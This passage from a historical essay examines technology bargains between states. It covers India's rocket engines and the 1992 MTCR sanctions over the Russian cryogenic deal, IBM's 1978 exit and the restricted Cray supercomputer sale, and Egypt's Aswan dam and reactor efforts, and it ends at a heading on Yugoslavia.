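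The 360-kilogram satellite Aryabhata reached orbit in April 1975. A power fault ended its experiments on the fifth day, but ISRO had learned how to build and operate a satellite. The Soviet Union also launched Bhaskara 1 in 1979 and Bhaskara 2 in 1981, and charged nothing for any of the three launches. In return, India let Soviet tracking ships use its ports, according to DNA's *Aryabhata was launched on this day in 1975*. Port access was a much smaller favour than the naval facilities at Visakhapatnam.

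In 1981 Europe's new Ariane rocket carried an Indian communications satellite on its third flight, also free of charge. Ariane's French backers were looking for customers. India disappointed them at first by ordering its next satellites from Ford Aerospace and launching the first two on American rockets, but it later became a regular Ariane customer.

### The Viking engine

India's best bargain of the period was for the Viking, a liquid-fuel engine that the French company SEP was developing for Ariane in 1974. SEP needed skilled people, and ISRO agreed to supply 100 man-years of engineers' work and 7,000 pressure transducers, which measure pressure inside a rocket. (Another memoir in Sharma's collection puts the number of transducers at 10,000.) In exchange, SEP gave ISRO the technology for the engine and the transducers, and neither side paid the other.

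About forty Indian engineers worked in France. They received the detailed drawings, sat in on design reviews, inspected parts and helped test engines. Back in India, ISRO and Indian firms made their own version, called Vikas. They tested the first one in France because India had no test stand ready, and it worked at the first attempt. Vikas powers the second stage of the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), the rocket India has used most.

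France could not have taken this technology back. Once Indian engineers understood the drawings and Indian factories could make the parts, India needed nothing more from France for the Vikas engine, whereas Tarapur still depended on its foreign supplier.

### Why India wanted a hydrogen engine

The PSLV was too weak to launch communications satellites. These orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where they stay over the same spot on the turning Earth. India's satellites weighed about two tonnes, and even later versions of the PSLV could send only about one tonne towards that height.

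ISRO's answer was a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Its advantage is the speed of the exhaust. The speed a rocket stage gains is

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass before burning ÷ mass after burning),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The Wire's *Why ISRO's New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget* gives exhaust speeds of 3.42 kilometres per second for the kind of fuel that Vikas burns and 4.55 for hydrogen. Suppose that an upper stage has to add 5 kilometres per second. With the Vikas fuel, 23 per cent of the starting mass is left at the end. With hydrogen, 33 per cent is left. That remainder has to include the engine and empty tanks as well as the satellite, so the extra ten points can make a very large difference to the satellite.

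A liquid-hydrogen engine is hard to build because hydrogen becomes liquid only at about −253°C. Many metals turn brittle at that temperature, and the pumps have to run reliably in it. Hydrogen also leaks easily.

### The cheap French offer and the dear one

ISRO could have bought this technology early. According to a history of the programme by former ISRO officials P. V. Manoranjan Rao and P. Radhakrishnan, cited in the Indian magazine Frontline, SEP also offered its HM-7 cryogenic engine for 1 crore (10 million) rupees towards the end of the Viking negotiations. ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on Vikas and the PSLV. It had also closed its own small cryogenic project after 1974.

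A study team recommended in 1983 that India develop its own engine, but funding began only in 1986. ISRO estimated that development would take about fifteen years alone and six with imported technology, so it tried to buy the technology abroad. Japan refused, and negotiations over the American RL-10 engine failed. Prasad, Jishnu and Kumar report in *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors* that the American company General Dynamics made an offer India could not afford.

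France now wanted 1,000 crore rupees (about 545 million dollars at 1991 exchange rates) for the HM-7, a thousand times its earlier price. It also wanted to restrict India's use of the engine for commercial launches. ISRO was inclined to accept, but the Finance Ministry refused.

Inflation explains very little of such an increase. In the mid-1970s SEP's rocket was unfinished, and Indian engineers were helping to build it. Ten years later Ariane launches were on sale, and India was a paying customer that might become a competitor. The French restriction on commercial use suggests that the prospect of competition helped raise the price.

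### The Glavkosmos contract

In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad, agreed to sell India two complete rocket stages, the technology to make more, and an option on three others for 235 crore rupees, less than a quarter of the French price. Each stage, consisting of an engine with its tanks and propellant, held 12 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen and produced 7.5 tonnes of thrust. ISRO planned to put the stage on top of a new rocket, the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), which it hoped to fly in 1995 or 1996.

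The Soviet Union's price was low partly because it was desperate for money, which also made it an unreliable supplier. S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, expected the United States to impose sanctions and the Soviet Union to give in. According to an opinion article in The Week, he later said that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me".

The trouble came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the supplier regime for rockets, which the United States and six allies had set up in April 1987. Its guidelines have no force as a treaty, but members are supposed to refuse almost all exports in its strictest class, Category I, which includes:

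- rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, whether they are missiles or satellite launchers;
- individual stages for such rockets;
- engines with a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more.

Total impulse is an engine's thrust multiplied by its burn time, which equals propellant mass times exhaust speed. The Soviet stage's total impulse is 12,000 kilograms × 4,550 metres per second, or about 55 million newton-seconds, fifty times the limit. Prasad and colleagues argue that the engine fell outside Category I because it was part of a stage, but stages are also in Category I.

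India's better argument was that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) guidelines promised not to impede national space programmes that could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Besides, neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to the regime. In November 1990, however, the US Congress had provided for sanctions on foreign organisations that traded against MTCR rules, whether or not their governments were members.

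On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. For two years neither could receive American goods that needed an export licence, sell to the United States or win US government contracts. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) also said the sanctions could be waived if the two cancelled their deal.

### Could the engine have served a missile?

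The United States based its case on the technology itself, regardless of how India intended to use it. Scherr (1992), in *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*, quotes the State Department's Richard Boucher: "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes". Officials worried most about know-how that long-range missiles also require, such as how to join rocket stages so that they separate and fire in order.

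India had given them a reason to worry in 1989, when it tested Agni, a ballistic missile whose first stage came from ISRO's first satellite launcher, the SLV-3. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam had led the SLV-3 project before he moved to the missile programme. ISRO had received a lot of foreign help while it was developing the SLV-3. In *India*, the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, lists German wind-tunnel tests of the rocket as help for missiles.

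Indian and Russian officials replied that the cryogenic engine was only for peaceful use. The physics supports their claim, because an army needs missiles that it can keep ready and fire quickly, while a hydrogen-fuelled rocket can take days to prepare and its fuel boils away if the rocket is left fuelled. No country had deployed a missile with such an engine.

India developed a long-range missile without the cryogenic engine, so stopping the transfer did not prevent it. In April 2012 India tested Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, before ISRO's own cryogenic engine had flown successfully. The concern about stage separation was also weak by 1992, because ISRO had already reached orbit with the four-stage SLV-3.

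The Space Review's *Is ISRO's "cryogenic curse" finally over?* therefore suggests that Washington acted for geopolitical or perhaps commercial reasons. The commercial explanation is hard to reconcile with the United States then opening the launch market to Russia, a far stronger competitor than India. American officials probably cared about missiles, but they applied a general rule to a technology it didn't fit well. Enforcing the rule also gave them a way to bring Russia into the MTCR.

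### Russia withdraws

Russia inherited the contract when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. It resisted American pressure for over a year, then agreed in July 1993 to limit the deal. On 16 July its foreign ministry told India that Glavkosmos could not transfer the remaining technology. The ministry cited force majeure, a clause that excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing, although the event in this case was the Russian government's own decision.

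The United States had offered Russia a place in its space station programme, with contracts worth 400 million dollars over four years. Russia could also launch nine foreign satellites into high orbit by 2000, at prices close to Western ones. India's contract was worth about 128 million dollars, according to Indian figures. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* puts it at 350 million, which is still less than the American offer. Zaborsky (2000) writes that the US Departments of State and Defense viewed launch agreements as a way to encourage responsible behaviour on missile exports.

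The bargaining model above leaves out what the United States did in 1993. It gave Russia, India's supplier, access to American customers in return for ending its sales to India, and made no competing offer to India. Russia needed that access, and India could not provide it.

Many Russians were angry. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the chairman of parliament, said that scrapping the contract would be "a national disgrace for Russia". Glavkosmos claimed to have already handed over 80 per cent of the technology and said the Indians were "ready to produce". An American diplomat replied that India could not complete the engine without the rest. Indian scientists also said they had received drawings, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. The next twenty years suggest that the diplomat was closer to the truth.

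India could have cancelled the whole contract, but Frontline reports that the government did not want to because Russia was its main arms supplier. ISRO accepted new terms instead.

| | January 1991 | Revised contract |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stages | 2, with an option on 3 more | 4, plus 3 more that India chose to buy |
| Mock-up stages for ground tests | None | 2 |
| Technology to make the engine | Yes | No |
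| Price in dollars | About 128 million | About 128 million, plus 9 million for the 3 extra stages |

The rupee cost rose much more than the dollar cost. In August 2010 a minister told parliament that India had spent 392 crore rupees on the seven stages and would pay 8 crore more (Lok Sabha, *Import of Cryogenic Engines*, 2010). The total of 400 crore was 70 per cent above the 1991 price, mainly because the rupee had fallen and Russia now wanted dollars, whereas Soviet trade had run on rupees.

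### From Russian stages to an Indian engine

The GSLV first flew on 18 April 2001, about five years late, and the Russian engine underperformed. By the end of 2010 ISRO had used six of its seven Russian stages, and two of the six flights had succeeded. Frontline attributes two of the failures to the Russian engine or stage and two to the Indian-built boosters strapped to the rocket's sides. Prasad and colleagues put the losses from the crashes of 2006 and 2010 at 256 and 225 crore rupees, which together exceed the price of all seven Russian stages.

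ISRO began work on its own version of the engine in 1994. Flight International reported that India allotted almost half of its 330-million-dollar space budget for 1995–96 to the GSLV, but the engineering was still slow. Prasad and colleagues single out vacuum brazing, a method of joining metal parts in a furnace without air, which took ISRO a long time to master for the thrust chamber.

The Indian engine first flew in April 2010. The pump that fed it hydrogen started normally, then stopped within about a second and a half, and the rocket fell. ISRO called off the next attempt in August 2013 because of a fuel leak in the second stage. On 5 January 2014 the GSLV reached orbit with an Indian cryogenic engine for the first time.

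### Did refusal help India?

The Wire describes the lost technology transfer as "a blessing in disguise" that set India on the path to self-reliance. Whether it was depends on when India would have had its own engine if Russia had transferred the technology as promised.

By ISRO's estimate of six years with imported technology, the engine would have worked in 1997, seventeen years earlier than it did. That estimate was probably too optimistic, because SEP handed over all of the Viking technology and the first PSLV still did not fly until 1993, nineteen years after the agreement. The same interval from January 1991 would end in 2010. The Viking case was slow, since the government did not approve the PSLV until 1982, so the Russian refusal probably delayed India's engine by between four and seventeen years.

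ISRO's own choices also caused delays. If it had continued the project it first funded in 1986 and taken the twenty years it later needed, it would have had an engine around 2006. It might have finished much earlier if it had accepted the HM-7 for 1 crore rupees.

Ariane rockets launched about a dozen Indian communications satellites between 1996 and 2013, generally for tens of millions of dollars each. Many of these satellites weighed well over the 2.5 tonnes that ISRO designed the GSLV to carry, so India would have had to buy those launches anyway. It would also have had to pay for its own rockets to launch the lighter ones. The GSLV that failed in April 2010 cost 180 crore rupees, about 40 million dollars. The money India would have saved on the lighter satellites was probably modest compared with the time it lost.

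ISRO did gain engineers who could design a cryogenic engine themselves. They then built the CE-20, a larger engine that burns some of its fuel separately to drive the pumps and discards the exhaust. This design wastes a little fuel, but it let ISRO test the parts independently. The CE-20 powers a heavier rocket that can lift about four tonnes towards high orbit and that launched the Chandrayaan-2 mission to the Moon in July 2019.

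The evidence suggests that India became self-reliant in rocket engines in spite of being refused cryogenic technology, and later than it could have. The engine that flew in 2014 followed the Russian design, and ISRO had seven Russian stages to learn from. The Wire itself says that without them the heavier rocket might not have flown until 2020 or later. The Vikas engine is the clearest evidence that refusal was not necessary, because India received that technology in full, learned to make the engine at home and has depended on nobody for it since.

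The change in American policy that led to the nuclear waiver also affected the space programme. The United States removed ISRO's headquarters from its list of restricted organisations in 2004, and India joined the MTCR in 2016 with American support. In July 2025 a GSLV with an Indian cryogenic engine launched NISAR, a radar satellite that ISRO and NASA built together.

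## India's computers, from IBM's exit to the Cray supercomputer

India's first long dispute over computers was with IBM, the American company that supplied most of the country's computers until the early 1970s. IBM left in 1978 because it would not share ownership of its Indian business. In the 1980s India wanted a supercomputer, the fastest kind of computer on sale, and had to bargain with the US government over who could use it.

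### IBM's second-hand machines

Indian engineers at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay finished a working computer in 1960, according to MIT's *The tech revolution that wasn’t*, an article about a book by Dwai Banerjee. The computer ran as fast as IBM's, but IBM had meanwhile released the programming language Fortran, which needed four times the memory the Indian machine had. India was short of foreign currency and could not afford to import more memory. The institute never built a second computer.

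In August 1974 India had 217 computers, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Department of Electronics* (1976), a report by the members of parliament who check government spending. IBM had supplied 143 of them, and its 1401 model, which dated from 1960, made up 48 per cent of the total. IBM imported used 1401s, reconditioned them in Bombay and leased most of them to Indian customers at the same rates it charged worldwide, according to Negandhi and Palia's *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development* (1987). Scroll.in puts the rent at 850,000 rupees a year, including maintenance and an engineer to help with programming. It adds that other companies did the same with old machines in other countries.

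The parliamentary committee had more specific complaints. IBM stated its prices in dollars although Indian customers paid in rupees. When India devalued the rupee in June 1966, IBM raised its rupee prices by 57.5 per cent, even for parts made in India. It later refunded some of the increase as a goodwill gesture, but only for the period up to the end of 1968. It also charged the railways 3,712 rupees for each disc pack (a removable storage unit), although it had valued them at about 500 rupees each in its customs papers. IBM replied that it had lost money in India overall between 1951 and 1965 and had needed an even larger increase to earn 10 per cent on its investment. The customers were partly at fault too. The railways had rented computers without working out what they needed, and the machines often stood idle.

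### Why IBM left

The government asked IBM to share ownership with Indians in 1966 and again in 1968. IBM said it would rather leave, and the government gave way. By the early 1970s India had more choice, because European and Japanese companies were selling abroad and many firms sold the parts for small computers.

The Foreign Exchange Regulation Act, in force from January 1974, limited foreign ownership to 40 per cent in most companies. Companies with sophisticated technology could be up to 74 per cent foreign-owned, and pure exporters could be wholly foreign-owned. IBM's Indian business was mainly leasing and simple manufacturing, so in November 1975 the Reserve Bank, India's central bank, told it to reduce its foreign ownership to 40 per cent.

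IBM offered exports, more advanced manufacturing and technical help in return for an exemption. In April 1976 it proposed splitting the business in two. Indians would own 60 per cent of a company running its four data centres, and IBM would fully own another that supplied computers and services and handled exports. That would have left IBM in control of the computers, and the government refused. On 7 November 1977 IBM replied that it would leave, as Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha a month later. It closed its operations in May 1978.

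IBM could have stayed in India as a minority owner, though many people remember its exit as an expulsion and the MIT article calls it a ban. The British firm ICL accepted 40 per cent, and the American firm Burroughs formed a joint venture with the Indian group Tata. The Wire's *George Fernandes and the Infamous IBM Exit* points out that the law and the parliamentary inquiry both came before Fernandes, a minister in the government elected in 1977, whom popular accounts credit with IBM's exit.

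IBM refused because India had little that the company wanted. The Indian subsidiary earned 0.07 per cent of IBM's net income, and Nigeria and Indonesia were making similar demands, so a concession to India could have cost IBM far more elsewhere.

### What replaced IBM

The political scientist Joseph Grieco counted the computers installed in India in each period. The figures below are his, as reproduced by Negandhi and Palia, with "others" calculated from his percentages. The last row gives the average number of years between a foreign model's US launch and its arrival in India.

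| | 1960–66 | 1967–72 | 1973–77 | 1978–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 31 | 106 | 6 | – |
| ICL | 2 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| ECIL | – | 5 | 77 | 98 |
| Four private Indian firms | – | – | – | 742 |
| Others | 9 | 17 | 89 | 103 |
| Average delay, foreign models (years) | 4.4 | 8.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

IBM's installations total 143, the same number the parliamentary committee counted in August 1974. If both counts are right, IBM installed no new computers during its last four years in India, and customers were already buying elsewhere.

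Many bought from the Electronics Corporation of India Limited (ECIL), a state firm under the Department of Atomic Energy. It installed its first computer at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in 1971, and over the next ten years the government gave it about 40 million rupees for research, according to a minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha (1981), the upper house of parliament. The Soviet Union, which helped India so much in space, mattered little in computing. The committee's 1974 list includes two Soviet Minsk computers and one BESM, compared with ten from the American firm Honeywell alone.

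After 1978 four private firms overtook ECIL. The largest, Hindustan Computers, had installed 390 machines by 1980. These firms designed and assembled mostly small systems in India and could import the components from many suppliers.

IBM's departure was quite a good deal for customers who only wanted to keep their old machines. IBM offered to sell them the equipment for three months' rent, about 212,000 rupees for a 1401. A new state company, the Computer Maintenance Corporation, bought IBM's spare parts and test equipment. But customers lost IBM's service, which had been excellent. A former IBM engineer who serviced the machines recalls on ibm-1401.info that most 1401s ran round the clock and that IBM aimed to have them available more than 98 per cent of the time. Large users also lost direct access to IBM's newer models.

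Negandhi and Palia conclude that India achieved self-sufficiency and narrowed the technology gap. Their evidence for self-sufficiency is good, since Indian firms installed most of the computers after 1978. Their evidence for a narrower gap is weaker. The average delay covers only foreign models, and it fell because India imported newer ones. They also show that memory in ECIL's 1975 computer cost 14 cents per bit, compared with 21 cents in an IBM model, but that model dated from 1965. Memory in ECIL's 1974 computer cost 25 cents per bit, more than in the 1965 IBM.

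Banerjee argues that India then lost its chance to build a computer industry because Indian businesses turned to software services, which brought quicker profits than manufacturing. IBM was also back by the mid-1980s. India relaxed its import rules in November 1984, and IBM soon won orders from the railways and the oil and gas industry.

### Buying a Cray

Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's government wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. A supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. American officials had distrusted India's intentions since its nuclear test in 1974, and they feared the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's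 main arms supplier.

The talks were deadlocked for a year. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspect it without warning, and India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. In December 1986 negotiators tentatively agreed on safeguards for a machine costing about $15 million. The terms were secret, but the United States had reportedly dropped both demands. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, President Ronald Reagan told Gandhi the following March that the package was a satisfactory basis for the sale.

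Japan also made supercomputers, so India had an alternative supplier. But in November 1986 the United States and Japan had agreed on rules for competing for this sale, which made it harder for India to play one off against the other. Washington still complained that the Japanese were breaking the rules. India had mostly political benefits to offer. The State Department wanted better relations with Delhi, while some in the Pentagon opposed the sale. In another letter from the National Security Archive, Gandhi told Reagan in October 1987 that the supercomputer and a fighter aircraft project had acquired "a special symbolic status".

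That month the two governments signed agreements on the sale, days before Gandhi visited Washington. India had asked for an X-MP/24, made by the American firm Cray Research, but settled for a smaller model, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. On 12 November, a minister, K. Natwar Singh, told parliament that the United States would release the X-MP/14 but not the X-MP/24, and that the processors in the two were identical (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987).

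The X-MP/14 had one processor and the X-MP/24 had two, so Washington was limiting the amount of computing power India got, not the type of machine. Cray could add a second processor after delivery, so the limit also depended on controlling upgrades. The two governments agreed to consult regularly so that later exports would keep up with advancing technology. Those exports may have included an upgrade to the Delhi weather centre's machine. The centre's (NCMRWF) history of its computers lists an X-MP/14 that entered service in March 1989, but *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* (Ahmed, 1997) calls the machine an X-MP/216, a model with two processors and four times the memory.

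### Who could use the machine

The United States refused to sell India the larger Cray supercomputer but sold it a smaller model, with restrictions on its use. A common version of this story leaves out the sale and says that India built its own supercomputer because the United States refused to sell it one. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, write that America "denied" India a Cray, but they also describe the sale of the smaller model.

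According to Martin and Raghuram, the Cray in Delhi was under direct American security until 1994, and space and nuclear researchers could not use it. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away engineers who needed "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Indian newspapers called this American high-handedness. Auerbach (1993) reports in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that Cray cited the same episode as proof that the safeguards worked. They did work in this case, but the episode doesn't show whether other attempts went unnoticed.

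Tech Monitor reports that Hong Kong's weather service later accepted strict terms for its own Cray. The computer stood behind a glass wall under 24-hour video surveillance. Only a few officers with security clearance could use it, and a senior forecaster was not among them.

Washington never decided whether to approve a second Indian purchase. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered a 10-million-dollar Cray, which the company built in about 1990. According to *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993), American officials proposed stationing Cray staff at the institute to monitor the machine's use, and India objected. After two years of argument within the US government, India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer and used the machine to test spare parts.

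The institute was much harder to supervise than the weather centre. The weather centre ran forecasts, so a guard could reasonably ask why a missile engineer was there. The institute did civilian science but also worked on rocket propellants and guidance, so the users who worried Washington had a legitimate reason to be there.

### PARAM

India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988, before the Delhi Cray arrived and well before the Bangalore sale collapsed. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* attributes the decision to delays in getting the weather computer and to confidence that Indian engineers could do the work. The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had built a small parallel computer in 1986.

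C-DAC had three years and 375 million rupees, about 27 million dollars at the time. Later accounts put the budget at 10 or 12 million dollars because the rupee had since lost more than half its value.

C-DAC could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, so it connected many cheap ones. A parallel computer divides a calculation among processors that work at the same time and exchange results. The processors lose time waiting for one another, and programmers have to rewrite software for them. C-DAC finished its first machine, the PARAM 8000, on schedule in August 1991. Its 256 imported processors had a combined peak speed of one gigaflops (a billion arithmetic operations per second), but it ran real programs at between a tenth and a fifth of that speed.

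Some claims about PARAM's speed are hard to take at face value. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Bangalore Cray. Halan gives the model's peak as 6 gigaflops, which implies about 0.21 for the Cray, so the figure compares peak speeds. The new model used a faster Intel chip, but a version with 16 of these chips reached only 0.1 to 0.2 gigaflops on real programs, out of a peak of 0.96. If the largest version ran at the same share of its peak, it reached 0.6 to 1.25 gigaflops, or three to six times the Cray's peak. That is well short of 28 times, though still impressive for a machine priced from 350,000 dollars.

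PARAM soon fell behind American parallel computers. Patnaik compares 16-processor machines from the mid-1990s:

- C-DAC's PARAM 9000: peak of 0.96 gigaflops
- IBM's Power 2 model: 4.22 gigaflops
- Silicon Graphics' Power Challenge: 5.76 gigaflops

C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs by 1996, four of them abroad. This is a modest number, but few developing countries had sold any supercomputers.

The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which the Americans most wanted to keep from using a Cray, also built a parallel computer. It considered relying on C-DAC, but in 1992 it decided to build its own from Intel processors because it thought its work was too vulnerable to outside decisions. The first version reached 0.05 gigaflops on a standard test, far below a Cray. Still, the centre's scientists had previously spent hours on moderate problems with old Norwegian computers, and they could now add processors without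 anyone's permission.

### What loosened the controls

American companies soon sold computers to the institute that had lost its Cray. IBM installed one there in 1994 that could do 1.4 billion operations per second, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998), an article critical of such exports. Digital Equipment Corporation supplied another in 1996. The US Commerce Department licensed both sales. On paper, the IBM machine was more than six times as fast as the Cray that officials had argued over for two years.

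PARAM may have helped to change minds in Washington. Lisa Kjaer of Cray's Washington office complained that the government had "essentially created competition for Cray". But Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, said that forcing India to develop its own supercomputer vindicated the policy, because a country that can make a pistol should not be sold an assault rifle. He had a point, since the Bhabha centre got less computing power, and got it later, than it would have with a Cray.

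Cheaper, faster ordinary processors were probably a bigger reason for the change than PARAM. By the mid-1990s the United States required a licence for computers above 2 billion operations per second, and it applied that limit to dozens of countries, including China and Russia. Most of them had nothing like PARAM. In 1992 C-DAC switched from a chip with a peak of about 4 million operations per second to one that could do 60 million. Once anyone could buy and connect such chips, the old limits covered machines that were too common to control. The same chips made PARAM possible, and India would have found it much harder to build a supercomputer if Washington had also restricted them.

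Indian machines also failed to displace American ones in India. In 1996 the Bhabha centre was planning to buy a Cray because its own computers needed modification for some high-speed work. A former C-DAC engineer who had moved to Cray's parent company said that PARAM had given inexact results on the weather centre's forecasting program. Vijay Bhatkar, C-DAC's director, replied that PARAM met the benchmarks even though the program was written for a Cray. Both men had a commercial interest in the dispute. In 1997 C-DAC and Cray competed to replace the old X-MP, and in 2001 the weather centre bought another Cray.

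The cost of maintaining the old machine shows why supervision of computing power tends to weaken. Cray still maintained it under the 1987 deal for 25 million rupees a year, which gave the Americans some influence over it after delivery. But by 1997 a replacement cost slightly less than two years of maintenance, so the buyer had less and less to lose by abandoning the supervised machine.

In 1997 IBM upgraded its computer in Bangalore twice without a licence, from 1.4 billion operations per second to 5.8 billion, and US customs opened an investigation the following year. IBM said it had no sign that the machine was used for anything but university research. The Delhi Cray had guards at the door, but the only check on the Bangalore computer's users was IBM's assurance. The United States now faces the same problems with upgrades and users when it enforces conditions on AI chips in data centres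 with many thousands of processors.

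## Egypt and Yugoslavia as a comparison with India

India had its own scientists, a huge market and a border with China, so other buyers might not have been able to get what India got. Egypt and Yugoslavia, which founded the Non-Aligned Movement with India in 1961, bargained with several of the same suppliers. Egypt got a large dam and a small research reactor, but all its attempts to buy an American power reactor failed, while Yugoslavia, the smallest of the three countries, managed to buy one.

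### Who would pay for the Aswan dam

Egypt wanted a dam on the Nile at Aswan that would increase its farmland by a third, control floods and generate electricity. In late 1955, Herbert Hoover Jr. put the cost at $1.1 billion in his *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)*. Gamal Abdel Nasser's government had promised the public the dam but could not pay for it alone.

The World Bank was the obvious lender for the dam. Its president, Eugene Black, said that Egypt could afford to repay at most 200 million dollars and that anything it borrowed elsewhere would reduce the loan, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* of 16 November 1955. Egypt had just bought Soviet-bloc arms through Czechoslovakia because Washington had reservations about selling it any, as Third World Centre's *From development aid to geopolitical leverage* (2026) explains. Whatever Egypt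 borrowed to pay for those arms could be deducted from the dam loan, which made hedging expensive.

TIME's *A Yes for Aswan Dam* reported that the Soviet Union had also offered to finance the dam, with 300 million dollars over 30 years at 2 per cent interest. In the UK Cabinet's *Aswan High Dam* (1955), officials considered paying for the dam with French and German help, but feared that the talks would drag on and Egypt would take the Russian offer instead. In December the United States and Britain offered 70 million dollars in grants to start work, alongside the World Bank loan. JTA's *U.S. and Britain Offer Egypt $70,000,000 to Start Building of Dam* reported that Egypt had to award contracts by competition, concentrate its own resources on the dam and restrain inflation in return.

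The Soviet offer was probably worth more financially. At the 6 per cent rate that Indian officials used for Tarapur, and assuming equal yearly payments, it would have saved Egypt about 115 million dollars. The Western grants were worth 70 million, though more might have followed, and the World Bank charged close to market rates. But Nasser told American officials that he did not want an army of Communist engineers in Egypt, so he valued the Soviet offer at less than its financial worth.

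Black went to Cairo early in 1956 to settle the terms. Egypt's finance minister, Abdel Moneim Kaissouni, argued with him at length, mainly to show his own colleagues that the Bank would not give way. Black did not know this and lost his temper, which apparently convinced them. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt* records that Egypt then accepted competitive tendering and agreed to delay the main works until it had settled how to share the Nile's water with Sudan.

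### The American withdrawal

Egypt sent counterproposals instead of quickly accepting the Anglo-American grants. In May 1956 it recognised Communist China, which annoyed Washington. In June the Soviet foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, visited Cairo, and John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, waited to see whether Shepilov would offer to build the dam.

No firm Soviet proposal appeared. In July the Egyptian ambassador, Ahmed Hussein, announced that Egypt had decided to deal with the West, and Nasser no longer thought the differences in wording important, as Allen reported in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*. Dulles told President Dwight Eisenhower that the Egyptians would now accept "our proposal on the original terms", but that American views of the project "had somewhat altered" (State Department's *Editorial Note*). On 19 July Dulles told Hussein that the United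 States was withdrawing its offer. Britain withdrew its offer too, and the World Bank loan, which depended on the grants, lapsed.

Dulles blamed Egypt's finances for the US decision to withdraw its offer to help fund the Aswan Dam. The dam was also unpopular in Congress, and the administration distrusted Nasser, who had bought Soviet arms and attacked Western policy in the region. A British minister later told the UK Parliament that Egypt had preferred to spend its money on arms and "subversive propaganda". Most of these complaints were months old by July 1956, however. What had changed was that Egypt had dropped its demands, apparently because it had no better alternative, and Dulles no longer believed that it had one.

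He was wrong about what Moscow would do next. On 24 July the Soviet ambassador told the press that his government would finance the dam if Egypt asked, as Byroade (1956) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*. Two days later Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which was mainly British- and French-owned, and said the canal's revenue would help pay for the dam. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the autumn, then withdrew under American and Soviet pressure.

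The Soviet Union lent 400 million roubles for the first stage of the dam in December 1958 and 900 million for the second in 1960, together about 325 million dollars at the official exchange rate. Egypt finished the dam in 1970. It had replaced its Western backers within three years and kept the canal, but it had to fight a war. The Soviet money included no grants and left Egypt with more debt than the Western loan would have. The Soviet Union could not take back the finished dam, which kept working after Egypt broke with Moscow in the 1970s.

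### Egypt's reactors

Egypt had sent a delegation to Moscow in January 1956, while the West's dam offer was still open, to negotiate for a research reactor. The Soviet Union agreed to build it for a token payment, according to *Nuclear Power in Developing Countries*, and in 1958 twelve Egyptian graduate students went there to study nuclear physics. The reactor opened at Inshas, near Cairo, in 1961. That book gives the reactor's power as 4 megawatts, but NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Facilities* and the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt's Budding Nuclear Program* give 2 megawatts, the size the Soviet Union was selling to its East European allies.

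A power station was much harder to get. Nasser proposed one at Sidi Krir, on the Mediterranean coast, in 1964. Egypt discussed a heavy-water reactor with the West German firm Siemens and a light-water reactor with the American firm Westinghouse, but both talks collapsed (NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Overview*). The Africa Portal (2023) policy briefing attributes the plan's end to the 1967 war with Israel, after which Egypt broke off relations with the United States.

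Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, moved Egypt closer to the United States. President Richard Nixon promised him nuclear cooperation in June 1974, a month after India's test, and American officials agreed on more detailed plans over the next two years. The 1978 law that disrupted Tarapur's fuel supply also applied to Egypt, which had signed the NPT but would not ratify it while Israel remained outside the treaty. Egypt ratified in 1981. It chose a site at El Dabaa in 1983 and received bids from Westinghouse, the French firm Framatome and the West German firm KWU, but abandoned the project after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 (World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Egypt*).

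Each attempt failed for a different immediate reason, but NTI also cites a constant one, Egypt's shortage of money. By the 1970s Sadat had also given up most of Egypt's ties with Moscow, so he could not use a Soviet bid to hurry the Americans. Russia eventually won the contract and is now building the station at El Dabaa.

### What Yugoslavia's break with Moscow was worth

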